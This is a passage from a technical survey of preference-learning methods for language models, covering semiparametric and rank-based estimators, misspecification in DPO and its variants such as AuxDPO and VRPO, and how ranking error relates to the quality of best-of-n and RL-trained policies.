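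Han's maximum rank correlation estimator, from 1987, uses pairs of comparisons. If the chance that a labeller picks the first response rises with the score difference, even in an unknown way, then a comparison that the first response won should tend to have a larger score difference than one it lost. The estimator chooses the weights that make this true for as many pairs as possible. For binary choices, this is equivalent to maximizing AUC, with comparisons as the items to rank.

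If the order in which the two responses appear doesn't matter, the objective has a simpler form. Write each comparison with the winner first, and let u_i be its score difference. AUC is then the share of pairs of comparisons for which

u_i + u_j > 0,

with ties counting half. Two correctly ranked comparisons always pass. If the model ranks one correctly and the other wrongly, the larger margin decides.

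Han's estimator compares each score difference with those of all the other comparisons, whereas maximum score estimation compares it only with zero. Averaging over these thresholds smooths out the step. For linear scores, the error of Han's estimator shrinks as n^(−1/2), faster than the n^(−1/3) of maximum score estimation. But unlike maximum score estimation, it assumes that the same curve links score differences to choices on every pair.

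### Preferences with an unknown link

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, brings this idea to language models. A link function turns a reward difference into a preference probability. DPO assumes it is logistic, while Kallus assumes only that it never decreases:

P(labeller prefers y to y') = Ψ(t), where t = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x)).

The target is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence κ of the reference policy. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, this policy is proportional to π_ref e^(r/β), so its log-ratio to the reference is r/β plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in t, and the unknown Ψ absorbs β. If the policy class contains the target, the preferences therefore depend on the two responses only through t, which econometricians call a single index. (Kallus also covers other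 divergences, with a different formula for t.)

An arbitrary link allows, for example, the 10% of random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Any increasing transformation m of t would fit the choices equally well, but the differences must also add up across three responses, so m must satisfy m(a + b) = m(a) + m(b). If the responses are varied enough, only multiplication by a constant does that.

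A wrong link can distort the rewards even when it leaves their order intact. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0, and labellers prefer A to B 75% of the time, B to C 51% and A to C 94%. (These figures come from one of the links in Kallus's experiments.) If the pairs are equally common, the logistic fit orders the responses correctly, but it makes the gap between A and B 4.6 times the gap between B and C, instead of 3 times. This matters because the gaps determine how the policy divides its probability among the responses.

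Kallus proposes three estimators.

- **Profiled SPO (PSPO)** finds the best non-decreasing link for each candidate policy and chooses the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate, and the objective can be rough.
- **Orthogonalized SPO (OSPO)** estimates the link by a smooth regression of the labels on t and substitutes it into the likelihood. Errors in the estimated link have only a second-order effect on the policy. The regression needn't be increasing, so a reversed index fits equally well, and a final step chooses the sign that correlates positively with the labels.
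- **Ranking SPO (RSPO)** maximizes AUC in Han's sense and never estimates the link.

With a simple policy class, OSPO and RSPO both have an error of about n^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. OSPO has the advantage with richer classes. In one case that Kallus works out, the bounds shrink as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO.

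All three leave the scale of the reward undetermined, because a change in the link can cancel the effect of multiplying t by a positive constant. The developer sets the scale after training by adjusting a single temperature until the policy's average divergence from the reference equals the budget κ. This step needs prompts but no labels, and with m prompts it adds an error of order m^(−1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. For a language model, Kallus approximates the adjusted policy by mixing the two models' outputs at each token.

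### What the surrogate costs

RSPO's guarantee applies to exact maximization of AUC, which is a step function of the scores. For training, Kallus replaces the step with the logistic loss:

log(1 + e^(−(u_i + u_j))).

The resulting method, Pairs-of-Pairs DPO, resembles ordinary DPO but applies the loss to sums of two score differences. Because n comparisons give n² such sums, in practice the method forms them within each batch. For AUC in recommender systems, *Rethinking Multi-objective Ranking Ensemble in Recommender System* (2026) uses differentiable ranks to reduce the computation to n log n.

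Replacing AUC with the logistic loss weakens the guarantee in two ways. First, an excess logistic loss of ε limits the AUC shortfall only to order ε^(1/2), for the same reason as in the classical calibration bound. Second, the AUC shortfall grows with the square of the error in the index, so small index errors have little effect on AUC. The error bound for the index, and therefore for the policy, is of order ε^(1/4), so halving it requires an excess loss 16 times smaller.

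A more basic problem is that ε may not be able to reach zero. The log-odds that minimize the logistic loss add up across three responses only if the link is logistic, up to a change of scale. With any other link, some excess loss generally remains however much data the developer collects. So Pairs-of-Pairs DPO relies on much of the assumption that RSPO was meant to avoid.

### Experiments with a known reward

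In the synthetic experiment, Kallus generated 1,000 preference pairs from a known reward, trained a small neural network to choose among ten actions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The link was an even mixture of two logistic curves, one shifted left by s and the other shifted right by s. At s = 0, the link is logistic. At s = 1.5, the largest shift, a reward gap of 1 gives the better action only a 56% chance of winning, while a gap of 2 gives it a 94% chance.

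At a fixed divergence budget of 0.2, OSPO had the highest average reward at every shift s. DPO and RSPO both got worse as s grew, though RSPO held up somewhat better at small shifts. Kallus attributes RSPO's decline to the logistic surrogate. PSPO was weaker overall, but its reward stayed roughly constant. OSPO's lead at s = 0 can't come from correcting the link, since DPO assumes the right link there. It may reflect easier optimization or less overfitting.

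The language-model experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, and prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplied the "true" reward, and Kallus drew preferences from a similar mixture link. Kallus presents the results as curves and describes them as a proof of concept for robustness to the link, not a benchmark.

These results are weak evidence for choosing a method. In the main runs, each policy trained on only 400 comparisons, and the evaluation used 64 prompts from the same set that supplied the training data. PSPO and OSPO also needed 5% of the logistic link mixed in to keep their gradients from vanishing. The synthetic results support OSPO more strongly, at least where the policy class contains the right answer.

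### When the class lacks the true index

Kallus's theorems cover an unknown link but not a reward class that lacks the true index, which is a much more serious problem. In that case, he expects each estimator to approach its own best approximation in the class, and these approximations may differ from one another and from the best policy available.

The length example shows how far apart they can be. Labellers agree on every pair in it, but length alone can't account for their preferences. The table gives the share of pairs that each method ranks wrongly with unlimited data and exact optimization, first when 10% of pairs are padded, as in the original example, and then when 35% are.

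| Method | 10% padded | 35% padded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum score | 10% | 35% |
| RSPO, exact AUC | 10% | 65% |
| PSPO | 10% | 65% |
| OSPO | 90% | 65% |
| RSPO, logistic surrogate | 90% | 65% |
| DPO | 90% | 65% |

Only maximum score finds the best ranking in both columns. Exact AUC fails in the second column because a padded pair's large negative margin outweighs the small positive margin of any 50-word pair. With a positive weight on length, two comparisons pass the AUC test only if neither is padded, which happens 81% of the time in the first column but 42% in the second. The logistic surrogate fails in both columns because the average of u_i + u_j is twice the average of u, so the weight on length gets the same sign as under DPO.

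Some preferences also cannot fit any single index. In the 60–60–99 example, if A scores above B and B above C, any non-decreasing link must give A at least a 99% chance of beating C, but labellers prefer A only 60% of the time. Even if each response has its own free score, exact AUC maximization puts B first, as the logistic loss does. The order B, A, C has a higher ranking error than A, B, C, but its AUC is 79%, compared with 73%.

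In the first column, OSPO fails because its regression fits the labels perfectly with either sign of the weight, and its correlation step then picks the wrong sign because a few padded pairs dominate the average. A developer could easily fix this by choosing the sign with the lower ranking error on held-out comparisons, which would give 10% and 35%, the best the class allows.

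## Misspecification in DPO and related objectives

DPO has no separate reward model, so its reward class consists of the implicit rewards β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) that its policy can express. A policy free to assign any probabilities could match any finite reward up to a constant for each prompt. But a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it can express only a small subset of all reward functions.

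An explicit reward model built from the same network can represent a different set of reward functions. It reads the whole response and applies one linear layer to the final hidden state, whereas the implicit reward adds up log-probabilities token by token. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both types from the same six language models, on the same UltraFeedback comparisons and with the same logistic loss. The implicit models usually ranked new UltraFeedback responses, paraphrases and translations less accurately, but did as well or better on maths and code. The researchers argue that the implicit reward depends heavily on the particular tokens, so raising it for one response may leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of reward models on diverse preferences, also found that an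 explicit 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 reward model ranked responses better than the DPO policy with the same backbone. Both results come from finite training data, so they don't show which class contains the better reward.

### Projection onto the policy's rewards

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where the policy class is the only source of misspecification. It assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, data are unlimited and training finds the exact minimum. DPO then makes the same KL projection as fitting a reward model, weighted by how often labellers compare each pair, except that the policy's architecture determines the set of available rewards. If that set contains the true reward, DPO returns the same policy as RLHF; otherwise, the policy it returns depends on the weights.

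Their example, relabelled here so that A is the best response, has three responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter t and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1, so their implicit rewards are βt, −βt and 0. The policy can rank A first and B last, or B first and A last, but it can never produce the correct order of A, B, C. The table shows the results for β = 1.

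| Method | Comparisons A–B : A–C : B–C | t | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | – | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.43 | 48%, 21%, 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO | 1 : 1 : 10 | −0.40 | 21%, 47%, 32% | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the true reward | any | 1.00 | 66%, 9%, 25% | 1.42 |

When labellers mostly compare B with C, DPO fits that pair by raising the probability of B. Since t moves A and B in opposite directions, this lowers the probability of A, the best response, and the policy ends up worse than the one it started from. With equal numbers of A–B and A–C comparisons, this happens once B–C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as either.

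A different surrogate loss wouldn't help, because the error comes from the policy class and the choice of pairs. With one parameter, every calibrated convex loss gives t the same sign, as in the length example. Minimising the ranking error directly would also favour B in the third row, where a negative t misranks 36% of the labels and a positive t misranks 64%.

Gopalan and colleagues' general setup draws both responses from the reference policy. If that policy is uniform and the draws are independent, the three pairs are equally common, so the reversal requires comparisons from another source. This is a realistic concern because developers often train on public datasets of other models' responses.

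DPO can lower the average reward even when the data are clean and balanced and the pairs are drawn from the reference policy. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 10, 1 and 0, and the policy's probabilities for them are proportional to e^t, e^(3t) and 1. With equally common pairs and β = 1, DPO sets t to about 0.06, which makes B more likely and A and C less likely. The average reward falls slightly, from 3.67 to 3.63. This happens because a reward gap of 10 produces almost the same preference probability as a gap of 5, while the average reward depends on the full gap.

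### When RLHF does better and when DPO does

Two-stage RLHF can't lower the average reward below the reference policy's if its reward model is exact. The reference policy is in the policy class and its KL penalty is zero, so the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty must have at least as high an average reward. In the three-response example, a reward model that can score each response independently recovers the true rewards from any mix of comparisons, so the last row of the table doesn't depend on the mix.

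Real reward models are misspecified too. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods under each combination, again assuming Bradley-Terry preferences, unlimited data and exact optimization. It evaluates a policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

| What the model classes contain | Result |
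| --- | --- |
| The true reward and the optimal policy | RLHF and DPO are both optimal |
| The true reward only | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may not |
| The optimal policy only | DPO is optimal; RLHF may not be |
| Neither, and both methods have the same reward class | RLHF and DPO tie |
| Neither, and one reward class is larger | Either can win |

RLHF and DPO tie in the fourth row because they minimize the same loss over the same rewards. RLHF's first stage therefore learns DPO's implicit reward, and its second stage returns the optimal policy for that reward, which is the DPO policy. Online DPO can beat both here because it collects and fits new comparisons on responses from the current policy, but it can't always close the gap in the second row.

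It is less clear which row describes practice. Shi and colleagues argue that the second is more common than the third because a policy has more to represent. For each token, it must account for the expected value of everything that might follow under the reference policy, whereas a reward model only has to score the finished response. But InstructGPT's developers trained a 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which could easily have been the bottleneck.

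The extra burden on the policy also costs data. In a two-token task, Shi and colleagues let the true reward depend on only k of d features. A reward model can exploit this and learn with an error of about √(k log d / n) from n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n even though its class contains the optimal policy. The second expression shrinks faster, so this comparison favours the reward model only while n is below roughly d²/(k log d). For d = 1,000 and k = 10 that is about 14,500 comparisons, ignoring constants. (A slower estimator, which searches over sets of k features, has an error of about k log d / n and keeps its lead.)

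Their experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. The results matched the second and third rows. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models also ranked responses better than DPO's implicit rewards as data became scarce. These models are small, and nobody knows how close a frontier model's policy class comes to containing the optimal policy.

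### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy keeps DPO's single training stage and gives each response an extra score, δ, that the policy doesn't have to represent. Without a constraint, δ could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. The remedy therefore restricts δ to changes in reward that would leave the RLHF policy unchanged.

For large β the policy stays near the reference, and a first-order approximation shows which changes those are. RLHF moves the parameters along the average of reward times the gradient of log π_ref(y|x), rescaled by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. Adding δ to the reward has no effect if

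E[δ(x, y) ∇ log π_ref(y|x)] = 0,

with y drawn from the reference policy. In the three-response example this means δ must be the same for A and B, because t raises one as fast as it lowers the other. The true rewards then split as

(2, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0).

AuxDPO can fit all the preferences exactly with βt = 0.5, regardless of how often labellers compare each pair. RLHF also approaches βt = 0.5 as β grows. At β = 1, AuxDPO only roughly approximates RLHF, with an average reward of 1.20 compared with 1.42, but its average reward no longer falls below the reference policy's.

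The language-model experiments tested the method by either training on UltraFeedback and evaluating on other benchmarks, or training and evaluating on separate parts of the same benchmark. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B's generated answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. DPOP is a DPO variant designed to stop the preferred response from losing probability.

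| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Another evaluation measured how often each model gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. For Qwen3-0.6B on RewardBench 2, training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered this accuracy by 8% relative to the base model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. Across three models with four settings each, only IPO did better than AuxDPO, and only in one setting for one model.

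These gains are substantial, but the theory may not explain them. The theory covers all possible responses, which far outnumber the model's parameters, so many different δ satisfy the constraint. The training loss has only two offsets per comparison, so an 8-billion-parameter model has far more parameters than there are offsets. If the gradients for the sampled responses are linearly independent, as seems likely, only δ = 0 satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation avoids this by softening the constraint to a penalty on each batch and keeping δ away from zero. The offsets may then work partly as slack that absorbs labels the policy can't fit.

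A further experiment does suggest that misspecification plays a part. AuxDPO still had a clear advantage over DPO when training was limited to the last block, or to a small adapter inside it, which are the settings that restrict the policy class most.

### The main variants and their guarantees

In Generalized Preference Optimization, Tang and colleagues grouped DPO's variants into one family by replacing the logistic loss with any convex function of the score difference whose slope at zero is negative. This condition is Bartlett and colleagues' test for classification calibration, so every method in the family passes it. Tang and colleagues also proved that the policy that minimizes the loss is the optimal RLHF policy for the reward that minimizes the same loss. Their proof minimizes over all policies, so it doesn't cover Gopalan and colleagues' example.

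Let u be the score difference, which SimPO computes from average log-probabilities without a reference policy, and let γ be SimPO's target margin.

| Method | Loss | What theory supports | Where the support ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−u)) | Recovers Bradley-Terry rewards that the policy can express | Can reverse a majority when preferences aren't Bradley-Terry |
| IPO | (1 − u)² | With a free score per response, orders responses by average win probability under any preferences | The average can contradict a majority |
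| SLiC | max(0, 1 − u) | Few errors if one policy fits nearly all labels with a margin | Can tie unequal responses under Bradley-Terry preferences |
| SimPO | log(1 + e^(γ−u)) | Gives the right sign on each pair taken alone | Bradley-Terry log-odds are no longer the best differences |

None of the four is guaranteed to find the best ranking in an arbitrary policy class. (SLiC also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.)

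IPO ranks responses in the Borda order described earlier if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution μ. The best score for a response is then twice its probability of beating a random draw from μ, plus a constant. The hinge loss's stronger guarantee from constrained classification doesn't extend to SLiC's score differences, for the reasons given earlier.

SimPO's margin can create misspecification where there was none. For the earlier responses with Bradley-Terry strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the log-odds add up exactly. With γ = 1, the differences that minimize the loss for each pair become 0.73 for A–B, 1.20 for B–C and 1.78 for A–C, but the first two sum to 1.93 rather than 1.78. The mismatch is small here, and the fitted order stays correct. RePO and SA-DPO, covered earlier, are variations on these losses. The sigmoid loss falls outside Tang and colleagues'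 convex family.

The shape of the loss makes little difference in training while the score differences are small. A smooth f is then close to a quadratic, so these methods all solve nearly the same least-squares problem with different strengths of regularization, and DPO with a given β behaves like IPO with half that β. The losses behave differently when labellers always prefer one response. DPO then keeps increasing the score difference without limit, whatever the value of β, while the squared and hinge losses have a finite target. On a summarization task, Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference policy for all the losses they tried, when they tuned β for each.

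### Reducing variance under a misspecified model

Another response to misspecification is to accept the wrong model and estimate it more precisely. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, do this with variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). They first train an auxiliary model that reads both responses together and so can represent cyclic preferences. They then train the policy on the usual loss with two additional terms:

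- minus the loss that the auxiliary model would expect on the same pairs;
- plus the loss that it would expect on fresh pairs drawn from the reference policy.

If the reference policy also generated the original pairs, the two terms cancel on average but remove some of the noise caused by the particular responses and labels in the dataset.

Ye and colleagues prove that this correction lowers the variance of the estimated parameters when the main model is misspecified. When the main model is correct, the improvement vanishes in large samples. They also split the policy's expected shortfall from the optimum into parts due to misspecification and variance, plus a smaller remainder. The correction doesn't change the misspecification part, so VRPO reaches the same flawed target with less data.

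VRPO's answers beat DPO's in 78% to 81% of comparisons on Anthropic's HH dataset, depending on the sampling temperature. The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. VRPO used a hinge loss in this experiment to keep its gradients stable, but the hinge loss doesn't explain the gain, because DPO with a hinge loss won only 40% to 46% of comparisons against ordinary DPO. VRPO's improvement over DPO was modest on a dataset of Reddit summaries.

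Lower variance alone seems unlikely to explain an 80% win rate. HH's responses came from Anthropic's models, and VRPO's two extra terms cancel only if the reference policy, a fine-tuned Qwen model, imitates those models closely. If it doesn't, and the auxiliary model is accurate, the first extra term cancels most of the original loss. VRPO then trains mainly on the reference policy's responses, labelled by the auxiliary model. That would change the target of the projection as well as its variance, and may account for part of the gain.

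### What a correct implicit ranking leaves open

A positive score difference in DPO means that the policy has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference policy. Suppose y is preferred to y', the reference policy gives each a probability of 10%, and training lowers these to 5% and 1%. The ratio of y's probability to that of y' has risen from 1 to 5, so the implicit ranking is correct and the loss has fallen. But both responses have become less likely, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which may not appear in any comparison.

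The policy may also still prefer the worse response. With Bradley-Terry preferences and an unrestricted policy, the optimum satisfies

log(π(y|x)/π(y'|x)) = log(π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y'|x)) + [r(x, y) − r(x, y')]/β.

If 70% of labellers prefer y to y', the reward difference is 0.85. At β = 0.1, this adds 8.5 to the log-ratio of y to y', which multiplies their probability ratio by about 4,800. If y' is more than 4,800 times as likely as y under the reference policy, it is still more likely under the optimal policy. Such gaps are common between long responses, whose log-probabilities sum over hundreds of tokens.

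Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only when the reference policy is good enough for the optimum to favour the preferred response. But, as they acknowledge, the formula above also describes RLHF's optimum. The two methods therefore still agree when that optimum favours the less preferred response. Their method adds a constraint that pushes the policy itself towards the preferred response, which may be desirable but changes the goal that RLHF and DPO share.

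In 2024 Chen and colleagues measured how often preference-trained models gave the preferred response the higher likelihood. Most scored below 60% on common datasets. Zephyr-7B, trained with DPO, scored 42% on AlpacaFarm's validation set, or 54% after dividing each log-probability by the response's length. By the formula above, a perfectly trained model would have scored about 99% and 98%, respectively, for typical values of β. These ideal scores are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty even though a few raters can agree by chance.

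They also trained models with DPO on HH and tracked the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. When the validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of them. If the reference policy favours the worse response by c nats, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only when the loss on that pair falls below −log σ(βc). At β = 0.1, that threshold is 0.31 for c = 10 but 0.007 for c = 50, which is far below the loss at which training normally stops.

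Later work has made it clearer that such figures are weak evidence about DPO as a reward model. Razin and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to distinguish Hamiltonian cycles, which visit every point of a network once and return to the start, from other orderings of the points. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly better than an explicit reward model's 98.0%, yet the model couldn't generate a single correct cycle. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin m while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of e^(m/β), so a probability that starts out negligible can stay negligible.

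SimPO avoids the dependence on the reference policy by scoring each response with the policy's own average log-probability per token. But the probability of generating a response depends on its total log-probability. A 100-token response at −1 per token scores above a 50-token response at −1.2, although the policy is e^40 times as likely to generate the shorter one.

The guarantee from Nishimori and colleagues that the policy improves on its reference also applies to DPO, but only if the implicit reward ranks all responses in the order of their true rewards. In the example with probabilities of 5% and 1%, the implicit reward rates the responses outside the comparison, taken together, above both y and y'. If those responses are worse, the ranking is wrong, and this can't be detected from accuracy on the labelled pair.

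## Whether fewer ranking errors make a better policy

Most of the losses compared so far are meant to minimize the number of misranked pairs. But users see responses, not rankings, so the value of a low ranking error depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### When order is enough

In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Doubling or cubing every score doesn't change which response is kept. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) that a reward model needs to match the true reward only up to a monotone transformation, meaning any change that preserves the order. Bradley-Terry training also tries to predict how often labellers prefer each response. In a longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in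 Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), they note that this may be a harder problem.

Their objective, order consistency, is the probability that the model orders a pair the same way as the label, which equals one minus the ranking error. They prove that high agreement with noisy labels implies high agreement with the true order. But the theorem applies only if the model agrees with more than 85% of labels, and judging by the InstructGPT agreement rate, even a perfect model would probably agree with only about 73% to 84%.

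A simpler argument gives a tighter bound than the theorem. If the truly better response wins at least half the votes on every pair, a model that ranks a pair wrongly disagrees with at least half of that pair's labels. A model that agrees with 99% of all labels can therefore have at most 2% of pairs in the wrong order, while the theorem's bound allows at least 40%.

Sun and colleagues also propose an alternative to Bradley-Terry. They split each comparison into two examples, labelling one response "won" and the other "lost", and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response. They use the classifier's log-odds as the reward.

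With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, this scores each response by its share of wins, so it puts B first in the 60–60–99 example, as the logistic loss does. It depends more than the logistic loss on which opponents a response faces. In the earlier example where A, B and C have Bradley-Terry strengths 3, 2 and 1, suppose labellers compare B with C nine times as often as A with B, and never compare A with C. B then wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the classifier ranks B above A, while the logistic loss still recovers the correct order.

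Sun and colleagues ran over 12,000 experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using an existing reward model instead of human labellers. They trained small reward models on fixed embeddings and measured the true reward of the best of 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, while the classifiers' performance fell less as the error rate rose towards 38%. In the Skywork experiments, the logistic loss clearly did better than a similar per-response loss, perhaps because the data were carefully filtered and the reward model was far larger.

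Comparing responses to different prompts also improved the reward models. The longer paper explains this by showing that, under certain assumptions, responses to different prompts differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, which makes labels more reliable. The gain seems unlikely to carry over to human labellers, who may have no clear answer when asked whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

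### Equal ranking errors, unequal costs

Suppose a language model gives responses A, B and C equal probability, and their true values are 10, 1 and 0. One reward model swaps the top two and another swaps the bottom two. Each misranks one of the three pairs, but choosing the highest-scoring response gives a true value of 1 under the first and 10 under the second.

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences, because the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to e^(r(x, y)/β). Adjusting β to meet a divergence limit corrects the overall scale of the scores but not the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The last column of the table uses a separate β for each reward, chosen so that every policy has a KL divergence of 0.3 nats from the reference.

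| Scores for A, B, C | Misranked pairs | Value of top-scoring response | Average value, best of 4 | Average value, KL-regularized policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 1, 0 | 0 of 3 | 10 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 10, 9, 0 | 0 of 3 | 10 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| 10, 0, 1 | 1 of 3 | 10 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 1, 10, 0 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The reference policy averages 3.7, so using the reward in the last row is worse than using no reward. The reward in the second row ranks every pair correctly but scores B almost as high as A. Under reinforcement learning, the policy therefore gives B 41% of the probability and earns less than it does with the reward in the third row, which makes a ranking mistake.

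A sigmoid loss at a very low temperature is almost the same for the first two rewards, and almost the same for the last two. Weighting each mistake by the difference in true value would separate the last two, because swapping A and B would add 9 to the error and swapping B and C would add 1. This weighted error is the right target for best-of-2 because its average over pairs drawn from the language model equals the value lost compared with perfect ranking.

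A low ranking error gives a weaker guarantee as n grows. Best-of-n can pick the wrong response only if the reward misranks at least one of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of candidates. The probability of a wrong pick is therefore at most n(n − 1)/2 times the ranking error. This factor is 120 for n = 16 and about 125,000 for n = 500.

### Rare responses with high scores

Reinforcement learning can turn a tiny ranking error into a bad policy. Suppose the reference policy produces a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the reward model gives it a score of 10 while scoring all other responses between 0 and 1 in the correct order. Only 0.2% of pairs drawn from the reference policy contain the harmful response, so the reward model misorders at most 0.2% of pairs. But at β = 1, the optimal policy produces that response at least 89% of the time. Best-of-n is safer when n is small. It returns the harmful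 response 1.6% of the time for n = 16 and 39% of the time for n = 500.

In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) judge a reward model by the value of the resulting policy instead of its prediction error under the reference distribution. They study numerical rewards that depend on one hidden direction in Gaussian data. Their training loss multiplies each squared error by e^(y/β), where y is the observed reward, so examples with high rewards count most. Lowering β can increase the policy's value, but it also makes the reward harder to learn.

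This weighting wouldn't help with the harmful response, because its observed reward is low. Weighting by the score from an existing reward model would help if that model overrated the response too. Higuchi and colleagues analyse such weights as the more practical option, but find that errors in the existing model narrow the range of usable temperatures.

### How strongly labellers prefer a response

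Under the logistic loss, the size of a learned reward difference depends on how often labellers disagree. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that disagreement is a poor measure of how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry scores would treat both improvements as equally large.

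This matters when a policy can't improve on every prompt at once. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during DPO training and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with. They also prove that no algorithm can always find the best available policy from choices alone. Suppose each of two policies is better on one of two prompts. Two developers could rank the responses to each prompt identically but disagree about which prompt matters more, and their data would be the same. (The theorem assumes choices without noise. If choices are noisy in a known way, their frequencies do reveal something about strength.)

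Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would pay for each improvement, and trained policies on those amounts with the squared loss. They first tested this on policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which policy they preferred overall. Their method favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83%.

In full training on the same kind of data, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often, 51.6% of the time against 51.1% for DPO. When the researchers weighted comparisons by willingness to pay, the gap widened, with 56.7% against 52.8% for DPO. The payments were hypothetical, but the experiment suggests that a policy can improve on the comparisons labellers care about most with almost no change in ranking accuracy.

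### Reward variance and training speed

Even a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can be a poor training signal. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study reward variance, which is how much the scores vary among the responses that the current policy generates for a prompt. If all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the policy gradient is close to zero.

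They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also show that, for any starting policy, a perfectly accurate reward can make progress arbitrarily slow by giving all likely responses nearly the same score. A reward that ranks almost no pairs correctly can still make progress fast from the same policy by giving a single good response a much higher score than everything else.

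To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They shrank the gaps between the true rewards without changing their order. Training on these compressed rewards improved the policy more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly.

After one pass through the prompts, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward, which combined perfect accuracy with low variance. The experiment also included only a few rewards. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the increase in true reward.

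High variance doesn't make up for inaccurate ranking. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the increase didn't lead to a higher true reward. Razin and colleagues also found that with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell. Their result is about the speed of policy-gradient training, so it doesn't apply to best-of-n, where they prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal.

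### Benchmark accuracy and policy quality

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term *proxy gap* for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces. The gap appears to be smaller for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn served as the true reward for judging the other nine. They measured what fraction of the improvement available from optimizing the true reward was achieved by optimizing each of the other models instead. This fraction's correlation with the model's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality.

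The choice of test pairs also affected how informative accuracy was. For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of highly ranked and middling responses, while for best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO moves the policy further towards high-reward responses, so mistakes among those responses matter more.

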